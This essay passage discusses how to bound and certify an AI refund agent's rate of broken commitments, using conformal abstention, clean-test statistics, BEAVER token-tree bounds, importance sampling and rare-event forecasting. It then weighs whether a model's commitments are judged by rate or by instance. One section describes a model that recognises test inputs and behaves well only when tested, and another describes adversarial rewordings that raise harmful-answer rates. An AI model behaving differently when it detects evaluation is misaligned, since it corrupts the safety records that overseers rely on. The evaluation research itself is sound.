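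Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on how often such a system must decline. Let μ be the agent's error rate if it answers everything, α the highest acceptable error rate among its answers, and d the share it declines. At most a share α of the answered cases can be wrong, and at best every declined case would have been wrong. So μ can't exceed α(1 − d) + d, which means that

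d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong and the shop will accept one wrong refund in 1,000, the agent must decline at least 1.9% of cases. Reaching that minimum requires a score that perfectly separates wrong refunds from correct ones. The shop's example verifier reaches about the same error rate by rejecting 4.8% of cases.

Confidence scores are often unreliable. In Kotte's tests, the models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Kotte applied cutoffs from one dataset to another. In 16 cases, the model's unfiltered error rate on the new dataset was above the target, and the system missed the target in 14 of them. A shop that set its cutoff on jackets might likewise miss its target when it starts selling electronics.

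Which error rate the guarantee covers also matters. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a system answers and is wrong from the chance that an answer it gives is wrong. Suppose the agent makes payments on 20 of 100 requests and gets two wrong. Then 2% of all requests led to a wrong payment, but 10% of the payments were wrong.

Finally, the past cases need correct labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that turn questions into database queries. A standard procedure labelled a query as right if it returned the expected result on one test database, where a wrong query can match by luck. With these labels, the procedure was meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of questions. When two experts judged the answers, they found that one model was wrong on 20.0% of questions and another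 on 17.2%. The shop would make a similar mistake if it counted every $80 payment as correct without checking which account received it.

### Whether declining keeps the commitment

If the agent has promised never to disclose a card number, withholding a doubtful message keeps that promise. In the earlier example, 2% of drafts would break the promise and the verifier would miss 5% of those, so the agent would break it in one case in 1,000. False alarms would only delay some harmless messages.

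For the promise to pay $80, the same verifier can make things worse. If nobody follows up on rejected drafts, those customers receive nothing. The shop then pays 0.1% of customers incorrectly and leaves another 4.8% unpaid, so it breaks its promise to 4.9% of customers, compared with 2% without a verifier. If staff correctly pay every rejected refund within the three days, the shop breaks its promise to only 0.1%.

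A verifier also can't catch a refund that the agent never drafts. The shop therefore needs a program that goes through the list of promises, checks the bank's records before each deadline and alerts staff to any refund still unpaid.

An agent that hasn't promised a refund doesn't break a commitment by honestly saying it can't arrange one, although it may have refused a customer it could have helped. Once it has promised the $80, it still owes the refund even if it says it can't pay.

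## Bounding the probability of a breach

To support a claim by testing that its agent breaks no more than one refund promise in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 trials that resemble real use and include no breach. Methods that use the model's own probabilities need far fewer runs, but so far they give either guaranteed but wide bounds for short outputs or estimates that can miss some kinds of breach entirely.

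### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the agent breaches its commitment with probability p on every trial, independently. The chance that n trials include no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n, where n is the number of clean trials, is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 1,000, so the agent could still break 1,000 promises in a million. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, a test of 3,000 trials would come out clean at most 5% of the time.

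If the test finds breaches, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method sets the upper bound on p at the value for which the chance of seeing that many breaches or fewer is 5%. The table gives this bound for each test result, in breaches per million uses.

| Trials | No breach in the test | One breach | Two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 21,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,100 |
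| 30,000 | 100 | 160 | 210 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 16 | 21 |

Only a test of 300,000 trials with no breaches meets the shop's target, and an agent that just meets the target would probably fail that test. An agent with a true breach rate of one in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about one in 2.8 million.

Most benchmarks are far too small to support such claims. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the Thinkingbox tasks on all 20 runs, but 20 clean runs of one task are still consistent with a 14% failure rate on that task.

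### Trials that resemble use

The 3/n rule applies only when the trials are independent draws from the same population as the real cases. If the agent has the gift-card fault, which affects one customer in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 real messages has a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers it. If staff write the 3,000 messages themselves and never think of gift cards, the test will find no breaches, and the bound will be wrong for real customers.

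Repeating a few prompts many times doesn't help with this. If the shop runs 30 messages 100 times each and sees no breaches in the 3,000 trials, it can conclude that the agent is fairly reliable on those 30, but nearly 10% of all messages could still cause a breach every time.

The shop also can't fix a fault and then rely on a clean second run over the same messages. The developers chose the fix because it worked on those messages, so the shop needs a fresh sample. If the program that grades the test misses 5% of breaches at random, the bound rises by about 5%. But if it misses every payment to a wrong account, the test can't bound how often those payments happen.

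### Adding up the tree of possible outputs

Running a model on a prompt produces one output, but the model also computes a probability for every token it could have written. BEAVER (Wadhwa et al., released December 2025, revised 2026) uses these probabilities to bound the chance of a breach on one prompt.

The method builds a tree of partial outputs. It starts from the empty output, runs the model once and creates a branch for each possible next token. It then picks the most probable unfinished branch, runs the model on that text and splits the branch in turn. The probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. When a branch reaches the end of a response, an automatic checker decides whether the response breaks the commitment. At any moment,

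lower bound on a breach = total probability of finished responses that break the commitment

upper bound on a breach = lower bound + total probability of everything unresolved

The upper bound counts every unresolved branch as a breach. The true probability therefore always lies between the two bounds, and the search can stop at any time.

In this example, an unreliable refund agent writes responses in which each phrase counts as one token. The first run of the model assigns a probability of 80% to opening with "Pay", 15% to "Sorry" and 5% to "Checking". After "Pay", the agent writes "$80" 90% of the time and "$74" otherwise, then stops. After "Sorry", 60% of the time it writes "no refund" and stops. Otherwise, it writes "for the delay" and then always pays $80.

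| Branch the search opens | Kept | Broken | Unresolved | Bounds on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty output | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| "Pay" (80%) | 72% | 8% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| "Sorry" (15%) | 72% | 17% | 11% | 17% to 28% |
| "Sorry for the delay" (6%) | 78% | 17% | 5% | 17% to 22% |

After four runs of the model, the chance of a breach is certainly between 17% and 22%. The 5% gap is the probability of "Checking", the only unresolved branch. The search stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above the tolerance the user sets. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that opens one branch per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs.

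### What BEAVER certified

The researchers tested five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The possible violations were revealing an email address from a leaked collection, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if it could prove that the chance of a violation was above 10%, and as safe if it could prove that the chance was at most 10%. It left the remaining prompts undecided.

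They compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones it has seen.

| Task | Longest response | Prompts certified as risky, relative to sampling | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | about the same | 3.5 seconds |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 1.2 times as many | 133 seconds |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 7.6 times as many | 123 seconds |

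The sampling verifier is a weak baseline for toxic text because, like BEAVER, it had to give bounds that are certain. Gemma-3-12B, for example, produced toxic text at least 68% of the time on average. If 14 of 20 ordinary samples were toxic, an exact binomial interval would put the rate above 45% with 95% confidence. Twenty samples of 32 tokens take 640 runs of the network, not many more than the 538 that BEAVER used on an average toxicity prompt. BEAVER's answer doesn't depend on which samples are drawn, but this matters less to someone who only needs a good estimate than to someone who needs a proof.

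*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also describes a search for violating responses, but it bounds the probability of harm only from below, so the method can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER, and it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER on both tasks they tried.

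### Why the bounds stay wide

To certify a breach rate of at most one in 100,000, BEAVER would have to resolve at least 99.999% of the probability. In the experiments, it fell far short of this on the two tasks with longer responses. The unresolved probability is spread over a huge number of branches, each very unlikely. With the model Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 took five to seven times as many runs, and the gap between the bounds still averaged 15 percentage points on code and 18 on toxic text. To save time in the experiments, BEAVER also dropped the least likely tokens at each step and counted them as unresolved. This alone left about 2% of the probability unresolved.

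The method is therefore much better at exposing a serious risk than at ruling out a small one. It could be more useful for a payment instruction, which is short and has few plausible versions. If a rule enforced during generation permits only a few texts, a program can score them all, leaving nothing unresolved.

BEAVER's certificates also hold only under the conditions tested. The published ones cover sampling at a temperature of 1, with responses cut off at 16 or 32 tokens. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so a company that rents access to a model usually can't use it. It also needs an automatic checker that uses only the response and always returns the same result for the same text.

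Agents that reason in writing before they act are harder to bound, because the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the answer that followed each one. For one of two reasoning models, nine of the ten coding prompts were risky after some pieces of reasoning and safe after others. A bound on the answer therefore needs an accompanying statistical statement about the reasoning.

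Reading the reasoning was not a reliable substitute. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the dangerous line.

### Making rare breaches common

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to occur naturally. The tester alters the model so that it breaches more often, samples from the altered model, and gives each breach a weight:

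weight = probability of the output under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose the original agent pays $74 once in 1,000 runs and the altered one pays it once in ten. Each $74 payment has a weight of 1/100. In 1,000 samples from the altered agent, the tester sees about 100 of these payments, and the estimate is (100 × 1/100) / 1,000, or one in 1,000. The same number of samples from the original agent would contain one breach on average, and often none.

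The method fails when the alteration makes some of the original agent's breaches much rarer. Suppose the original agent also pays $800 once in 1,000 runs, but the altered one does so only once in a million. A thousand samples from the altered agent will almost certainly contain no $800 payment, so the estimate will be half the true breach rate, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to harmful answers. They added a vector to each model's internal activations to push it towards unsafe responses. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

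They also showed that a single greedy answer is weak evidence about sampled ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Errors by the model that judged the answers could explain part of that increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if none was harmful. The researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

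The probabilities of much rarer events can now be estimated on small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with training included.

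The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. If the estimate were one in 100 million, the true probability could be anywhere from one in six million to one in 1.6 billion. Even one in six million would easily be low enough for the shop. But Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights can't be used to verify that the altered model covers unobserved breaches, so the result isn't an upper bound.

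### Rare failures across inputs

An agent with greedy decoding on an exact server gives one output per prompt, so its probability of a breach depends on which prompts it receives. Wu and Hilton studied an early version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a random input would make a tiny model rank a particular token first, and chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true values with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

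Importance sampling over inputs worked best. Wu and Hilton were also interested in a second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates to values it has never produced. This can work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Their extreme example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where it is easy to estimate how often a given hash occurs but infeasible to find an input that produces it.

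Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models and found that the estimates were biased. The methods that search for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tended to estimate too high. A new method that moves step by step through the space of activations was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring punished underestimates heavily, the extrapolation method scored best. A shop deciding whether to let an agent make payments should also prefer that method, because an estimate of zero would falsely reassure it.

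### Forecasting from a small sample

The shop may know how its agent behaves on 1,000 messages and want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such forecasts from the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behavior. They convert each probability to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest queries, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

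When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the query counts tested, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, because computing that takes a single run of the model. But a real breach can take many forms.

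Extending the straight line also assumes that riskier queries seen later will follow the same pattern as the ten riskiest in the test. The gift-card fault would break this assumption. If no test message mentions a gift card, the ten highest scores come from ordinary slips, and the line can't be used to predict a message that fails every time.

### From one prompt to a population

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to others, so Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a fixed collection, ran BEAVER on each, and computed an exact binomial confidence interval from the number certified as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, BEAVER certified 54 of the 300 as risky, so with 95% confidence it would certify between 13.8% and 22.8% of the collection as risky. The true share of risky prompts could be higher, because the count excludes prompts that BEAVER left unresolved.

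In the detailed results, the lowest guaranteed share of risky prompts was 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text. The researchers report a minimum of 42% for every task and model, but that figure holds only for email addresses.

For the shop, the number of prompts limits what even perfect per-prompt bounds can show. Suppose it samples 3,000 customer messages and proves for each that the chance of a breach is at most one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, up to one message in 1,000 could still be worse than that, and the agent might fail on those every time. The overall breach rate could therefore be as high as

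0.1% × 1 + 99.9% × 0.01% ≈ 0.11%

Tighter bounds on each message would barely reduce this figure. Reducing it substantially would require either more messages or a safeguard that works the same way whatever the customer writes.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Someone trying to extract an $800 refund chooses their message deliberately. If one wording in a million makes the agent pay, ordinary customers will hardly ever use it, so a population bound can be correct and very low yet give no protection against an attacker who has found that wording. Wadhwa and colleagues included adversarial instructions in their collection, but their result covers random draws from those instructions, not attacks invented later. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and warn that adversaries may adapt.

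The simpler reason a per-prompt bound fails is that the attacker can choose another prompt. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. The first number is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling, but when the researchers sampled answers to the rewordings they had rated riskiest, harmful answers did appear after fewer attempts.

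### When the model can recognise a test

All these methods measure the model on test inputs. A test order may have a customer called "Test User", a round order number and a bank that answers instantly. If the agent behaves better when it sees such signs of a test, its test record will be better than its record with customers.

Suppose the agent recognises a share r of the trials as tests and never breaches on those, but behaves on the rest as it would in real use. Only the unrecognised trials then carry information, and the bound after n clean trials becomes

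p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the agent recognises 90% of 3,000 trials as tests, the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognises them all, a clean record gives no bound on the probability of a breach in use. The tester usually doesn't know what fraction of trials the agent recognises, and an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

BEAVER and importance sampling also have this problem. They can find breaches that are rare on a test prompt, but a model that recognises the prompt as a test may give those breaches almost no probability. The resulting bound would be correct for the test prompt but wouldn't apply to a customer's message.

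Wu and Hilton discuss the most worrying version, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. They suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model could meet in use, and estimating how often a catastrophe would occur. Real messages would be a tiny part of such a distribution, so the estimate would have to be accurate for extremely rare events. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident on a nonsensical input.

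The shop can test refunds more directly by starting with small payments and checking each one against the bank's records, so that the trials are real cases. After 3,000 refunds without a breach, the 3/n rule applies to the customers the shop serves, provided that later customers resemble them and the agent doesn't behave differently when the sums are larger.

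## Whether a commitment must be judged by its rate

Engineers measure how often a model keeps a commitment, but this doesn't mean the model can only commit to a rate. Suppose a shop promises a customer an $80 refund by a certain date. How often the shop pays refunds on time helps to show whether it should have made the promise, but the shop keeps the promise only if this customer receives the $80 by that date.

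### The argument for a rate

The argument has three premises:

1. A language model gives every possible output some probability, including outputs that break a commitment.
2. No test can show that the probability of a breach is zero.
3. An obligation can bind a party only to what that party can do.

It concludes that nobody can hold a model to a commitment every time, and that a model can owe at most a low rate of breaches. On this view, the shop's agent keeps its commitment as long as it pays, say, 99.9% of refunds correctly. A customer who gets $74 instead of the correct refund has been unlucky, but nobody has broken a commitment.

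The claim about probability is true of unrestricted sampling but false of many real systems. A rule enforced during generation gives a forbidden output a probability of exactly zero. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, a given prompt either always causes a breach or never does. A wrong record, a faulty rule or a failed disk might still cause a breach, but the same is true of an ordinary payroll program or a bank clerk. If that possibility turned every promise into a promise about rates, nobody could make any other kind of promise, and the reason would have nothing to do with language models.

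Tests can't show a risk of zero. This limits what the shop can demonstrate in advance, but people owe many things that they can't prove they will do. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, rejects the idea that an act is up to us only if forming the intention gives us adequate evidence that we will do it. Someone who knows the divorce statistics may lack such evidence about their own marriage but is still obliged to be faithful. If the shop owed only what it could prove, it couldn't owe a breach rate below 0.1% either, because no finite test can show with certainty that the rate is that low.

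### Whether "can" requires certainty

The remaining premise is the principle philosophers call "ought implies can". It supports the conclusion only if "can" means "is certain to succeed", which isn't its ordinary meaning. *Abilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010, revised 2025) discusses a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses, but who presumably had the ability to make it. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) likewise notes that a person might fail to perform a chosen act even though the act was possible.

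One response is that the golfer has a general ability to make such putts but lacked the specific ability to make this one, because trying did not lead to success. But if obligations required this kind of specific ability, anyone who honestly tried and failed to meet an obligation would never have had it. For example, an agent that tried to pay $80 but wrote "74" would never have owed the $80.

A single success doesn't prove an ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gives the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime but can't repeat it. An agent that pays the right amount once in 1,000 runs is in the same position. Kenny also points out that someone can pick a card that is either red or black on request without being able to pick a red one. Similarly, an agent that is equally likely to write "80" or "74" can reliably produce one of the two amounts but lacks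 the ability to pay the right one.

An agent can therefore have an ability despite a small chance of failure, but a small chance of success isn't enough to give it one. In Jaster's theory, as simplified by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to act. This doesn't support the rate view, because the rate only determines whether the agent has the ability. The ability is still to pay $80, so "ought implies can" gives no reason to replace the promised payment with a rate.

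A commitment to a rate could also fail. Suppose the agent has a 99.9% chance of paying each refund correctly, independent of the others, and the shop commits to paying at least 999 of the next 1,000 correctly. The chance of no errors is 36.8%, and the chance of exactly one is also 36.8%, so the shop would break this commitment about 26% of the time by chance alone.

To claim that the shop can be sure of delivering what it owes, a defender would have to say that it owes each customer only a 99.9% chance of $80. A customer who received $74 would then have received everything the shop owed. But the agent promised a sum by a deadline and didn't mention a probability.

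The shop can still agree to a rate openly. It might hire a payments company that commits to delivering 99.9% of transfers on time each month, with a penalty for any month that falls short. The company has then promised a rate, and each month is an instance in which it keeps or breaks that commitment.

### What the shop owes each customer

Löhr (2025) emphasises in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a promisor owes the promised act to a particular person and not to the community at large. David Hume remarked that every new promise imposes a new obligation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises). A shop that promises refunds to a thousand customers therefore has a thousand obligations, one to each customer. If it pays 999 of them, those customers cannot release it from its debt to the other one.

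A rate standard would also permit deliberate breaches. A shop that had to pay only 99.9% of its customers could pick one in every 1,000, perhaps the one who complained most, and keep that customer's $80 without breaking its commitment. But if its rate fell to 99%, it would have broken its commitment even to the customers it had paid in full and on time.

It is also unclear which rate should count. The agent with the gift-card fault pays 99.9% of all customers correctly but none of those who mention a gift card. A customer who mentions a gift card belongs to both groups, and the promise doesn't specify which rate to use. Checking whether that customer received $80 doesn't require choosing a group.

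The main objection to judging each instance is that the shop can then break a promise through bad luck, despite every reasonable precaution. That standard would be harsh if every broken promise deserved blame. But the shop can owe a customer the missing $6 without being to blame, and a customer who asks for it isn't necessarily accusing anyone of carelessness.

### Policies as general intentions

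Some philosophers think that people should judge their actions as parts of a larger pattern. Michael Bratman considers a diner who prefers a pattern of one glass of wine at dinner to a pattern of two, but who is often tempted at the table to have a second glass just this once. A diner who decided afresh each evening might have two glasses most nights. Bratman asks whether it is rational to adopt a policy of one glass and stick to it when tempted.

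Gauthier considers two farmers who would both do better by helping each other than by harvesting alone. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the neighbour's a week later. The first farmer plans to sell the farm and retire to Florida after the harvest. Once the neighbour has helped, returning the favour would mean work with no benefit to the first farmer. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help, so each harvests alone.

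Gauthier concludes that the farmer should compare whole courses of action rather than single acts. The farmer would gain most by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but nobody can plan to do both, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to honour it. The best course the farmer can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier had earlier argued on similar grounds that people should adopt a disposition to keep mutually beneficial agreements. Critics reply that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are not worth doing.

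For some purposes, it makes sense to judge a software agent's overall policy. The shop's staff choose the model, the settings and the checks before any customer writes in, not the token that becomes the amount of a refund, so they need to know how the agent will behave across all the messages it might receive. Customers also look at the shop's general record when deciding whether to trust it.

But Bratman's policies and Gauthier's dispositions are not probability distributions. The diner's policy is a general intention to drink one glass at every dinner, not at 99.9% of dinners, so having a second glass on one evening in 1,000 departs from the policy that evening.

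Gauthier's farmer also gives an assurance about one particular harvest. A farmer who secretly planned to draw a random number and stay at home in one case out of 1,000 wouldn't fully intend what the assurance said. Gauthier's argument in fact supports judging the instance, because it explains why the farmer should help on the very occasion when helping no longer pays. The shop is in the same position once it has the jacket back. (Gauthier writes about assurances instead of promises to keep morality out of the discussion, so his argument concerns what is rational rather than what the shop owes.)

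### When it is responsible to promise

Rates matter more to whether the shop should make the promise at all. Marušić argues that a promise is sincere only if the person making it believes they will keep it. Someone who gives a friend's train a 66% chance of arriving on time can't sincerely say that it will. Someone who gives their marriage a 66% chance of lasting would have the same difficulty vowing to stay for life.

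Marušić nevertheless defends such vows. When an act is up to us, we can settle whether we will do it by considering our reasons, instead of predicting our behavior from statistics. We can then rationally believe that we will succeed even when the evidence suggests otherwise. In his account, an act is up to us if we could fail only by ceasing to try. Giving up smoking meets this test, but getting into Yale Law School does not, because an applicant can do everything possible and still lose to stronger competitors.

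A sampling error is more like being rejected from law school than relapsing into smoking. If the agent writes "74" by chance, it isn't because someone at the shop stopped trying. The shop can only predict what its agent will do, just as the traveller's friend can only predict when the train will arrive. Marušić's defence of promising against the evidence doesn't apply, so the shop has to rely on evidence such as the agent's test record.

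In *Promising to Try* (2015), a response to Marušić's *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), D'Cruz and Kalef argue that responsible promisors generally follow the evidence, so someone who recognises a significant chance of failure should promise only to try. For example, someone with an unreliable car should promise a travelling friend to try to reach the station by five, so that the friend knows to make other plans. An Olympic luger can responsibly promise her daughter to try for a gold medal, but not to win one. D'Cruz and Kalef allow exceptions in emergencies, such as promising to catch a frightened child who must jump from a burning building.

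By this standard, an agent that pays correctly on only 80% of runs shouldn't promise refunds outright. If it pays correctly on 99.9% of runs, the risk of getting a single $80 refund wrong is small enough that the shop can reasonably promise the money itself.

A promise to try can also be an evasion. In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) objects that when an act is entirely up to us, promising merely to try makes our choice seem to depend on circumstances beyond our control. Suppose the shop says it will try to pay refunds, although a simple program could check each payment against the stored promise. Any wrong payments would then look like bad luck, though they resulted partly from the shop's decision not to install the program.

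If the shop installs the program and has staff correct every payment it rejects, the shop can keep trying to make the refund until the deadline. The refund is then nearly "up to the shop" in Marušić's sense. A promise not to disclose a card number can't be retried once it is broken.

### Judging the policy and the instance separately

These arguments support judging the shop's policy separately from the individual instance. The policy shows whether the shop made its promise competently and in good faith, but whether it broke the promise and what it now owes depend on what happened in that instance.

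| | Customer receives $80 in time | Customer doesn't receive $80 in time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is reliable, and the shop knows of no fault affecting this customer | The shop made a responsible promise and kept it | The shop broke its promise and owes a remedy, but may deserve little blame |
| The agent is unreliable, or the shop knows of a fault affecting this customer | The shop kept a promise it shouldn't have made | The shop broke a promise it shouldn't have made, and owes a remedy |

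An unreliable agent that happens to pay correctly is like Kenny's darts player. The customer has no claim against the shop, but the shop has good reason to stop using the agent.

This answer leaves open how reliable an agent must be. Marušić finds it puzzling how strong a belief a sincere promise requires, and D'Cruz and Kalef don't give a number for a "significant" chance of failure. The threshold presumably depends on the stakes. A one in 1,000 risk of failure may be acceptable when the failure is an $80 refund that staff can correct, but too high when it is the disclosure of a customer's medical records.

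Making many promises creates another difficulty. A shop that makes 10,000 refund promises with an agent that is 99.9% reliable will almost certainly break at least one. It can reasonably expect to pay each customer correctly while knowing that it will probably fail some of them. A person who makes a few promises a year rarely faces this problem. To act in good faith, the shop also has to look for the breaches it expects and set aside money and staff time to correct them.

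Good faith also depends on what the shop knows about each customer. Once it discovers the gift-card fault, it can't use its 99.9% average to justify promising a refund to someone whose message mentions a gift card. It has to fix the fault, arrange to issue the refund another way, or tell the customer that it can't promise one.

### People and aircraft

People judge each other both by their overall record and on each promise, so it seems fair to judge a model in the same two ways, even though people don't keep every promise. A homeowner uses a builder's record to decide whether to hire them, and checks the roof to see whether they did the job. If the roof leaks, the builder has failed at that job, even if their previous 999 roofs were sound.

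However, people and language models often break commitments for different reasons. A smoker who relapses has given in to temptation, and more resolve might have prevented it. Resolve can't prevent a model's sampling error, but an engineer may be able to remove the cause completely. The error may therefore deserve less blame than a person's broken promise, but a developer who knows how to prevent such errors and chooses not to may deserve more.

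Aviation seems to accept a rate, since the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A fleet that flew 100 million hours at exactly this rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe. Such a target helps regulators decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. But a flight that crashes wasn't safe, even if the fleet met the target, and nobody would expect a passenger's family to accept the target as a complete answer to their loss.

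### When a filter prevents the breach

Suppose the agent drafts a payment of $74, and a program replaces it with $80 before any money moves. The shop has kept its commitment, but the model would have broken it without the program.

Philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. The program doesn't change the model's narrow abilities, because the model itself is the same. But the model and the program together can pay refunds much more reliably than the model can alone.

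The filter doesn't remove the model's tendency to underpay, so the underpayments will reappear if the shop moves the agent to a department without the filter. Similarly, philosophers say that a crystal glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although the packing would stop it from breaking if someone struck it.

Now suppose the agent drafts $80 and the filter has nothing to correct. This resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a person chooses an act without interference, while someone else stands ready to alter the person's brain if they are about to choose differently. Frankfurt holds the person responsible for the act, even though they couldn't have done otherwise. By analogy, the model deserves credit for drafting the right payment even if the filter would have blocked a wrong one. (The analogy concerns how to measure the model's performance, and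 doesn't establish that the model is morally responsible.)

The shop should therefore record both the share of drafts that break the commitment and the share of customers who don't receive the right refund in time. The first figure measures the model, and the shop needs it to decide where it can safely use the model. Customers care only about the second, which measures the whole system, because the shop owes them the money and can use any combination of models, programs and staff to pay it.

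### Whether a model can owe anything

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that current language models can't bear moral responsibility. In his view, a responsible agent's thoughts must have meaning for the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. A model only draws tokens from a learned distribution, and random variation doesn't make it the author of the result. Voting among sampled answers doesn't help either, because a system can select the most frequent answer without recognising any reasons for it.

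Keshet compares such systems to a thermometer that displays the wrong temperature. The thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Responsibility for a model remains with its designers, deployers and users, and with institutions. On this view, the $74 payment is a malfunction of the model and a breach by the shop.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't the same as choice. If it were, raising the sampling temperature would make a model more responsible. But greedy decoding removes the randomness, and Keshet wouldn't regard a model that used it as responsible either. His conclusion therefore depends mainly on the claim that a model's internal states have no meaning for the model.

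Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, could reject this claim. Keshet replies that matching the input and output behavior of a mind doesn't establish that a system's states mean anything to it. This shows that behavior isn't proof of meaning, but not that the meaning is absent. Keshet also writes that developers don't use sampling during training, but they do in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from responses it has sampled.

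Löhr argues that assigning all responsibility to companies leaves a gap. If someone orders chocolate through a shopping assistant and receives socks, the company owes the apology. But suppose a household assistant agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. According to the manual, the assistant would learn from its mistakes, and technicians find nothing wrong with it. Löhr thinks the company isn't responsible for the cold dinner, and the assistant doesn't seem capable of responsibility either.

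Löhr concludes that people must either extend the concept of responsibility to such systems or accept that the systems don't really speak. He prefers to extend the concept. Tiehen (2026) defends the other option in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, arguing that making a promise requires an understanding of other minds and that language models lack this understanding.

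Other philosophers reject the gap. Some treat a chatbot as a proxy for the person or company behind it, who makes the promise. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues more generally that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. Löhr objects to the proxy view, arguing that a company can't control or predict everything a learning assistant says.

The company's defence in the oven example is close to the rate view. It claims that it owed the user a device that usually works and improves over time, and that it supplied one. If that is all the company owes, and the assistant owes nothing, the user has nobody to hold to the promise about the oven. But the user can complain to the company if it accepts responsibility for each promise it lets the assistant make.

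The shop's agent speaks for a business about the business's own money. The shop may not control every token, but it can check a payment before it leaves the account. Löhr's chocolate example also supports treating the shop as the debtor. His argument is stronger for a personal assistant that makes promises no company has agreed to fulfil. A developer who won't take responsibility for those promises can design the assistant to say only what it will try to do, so the user knows to check the oven.
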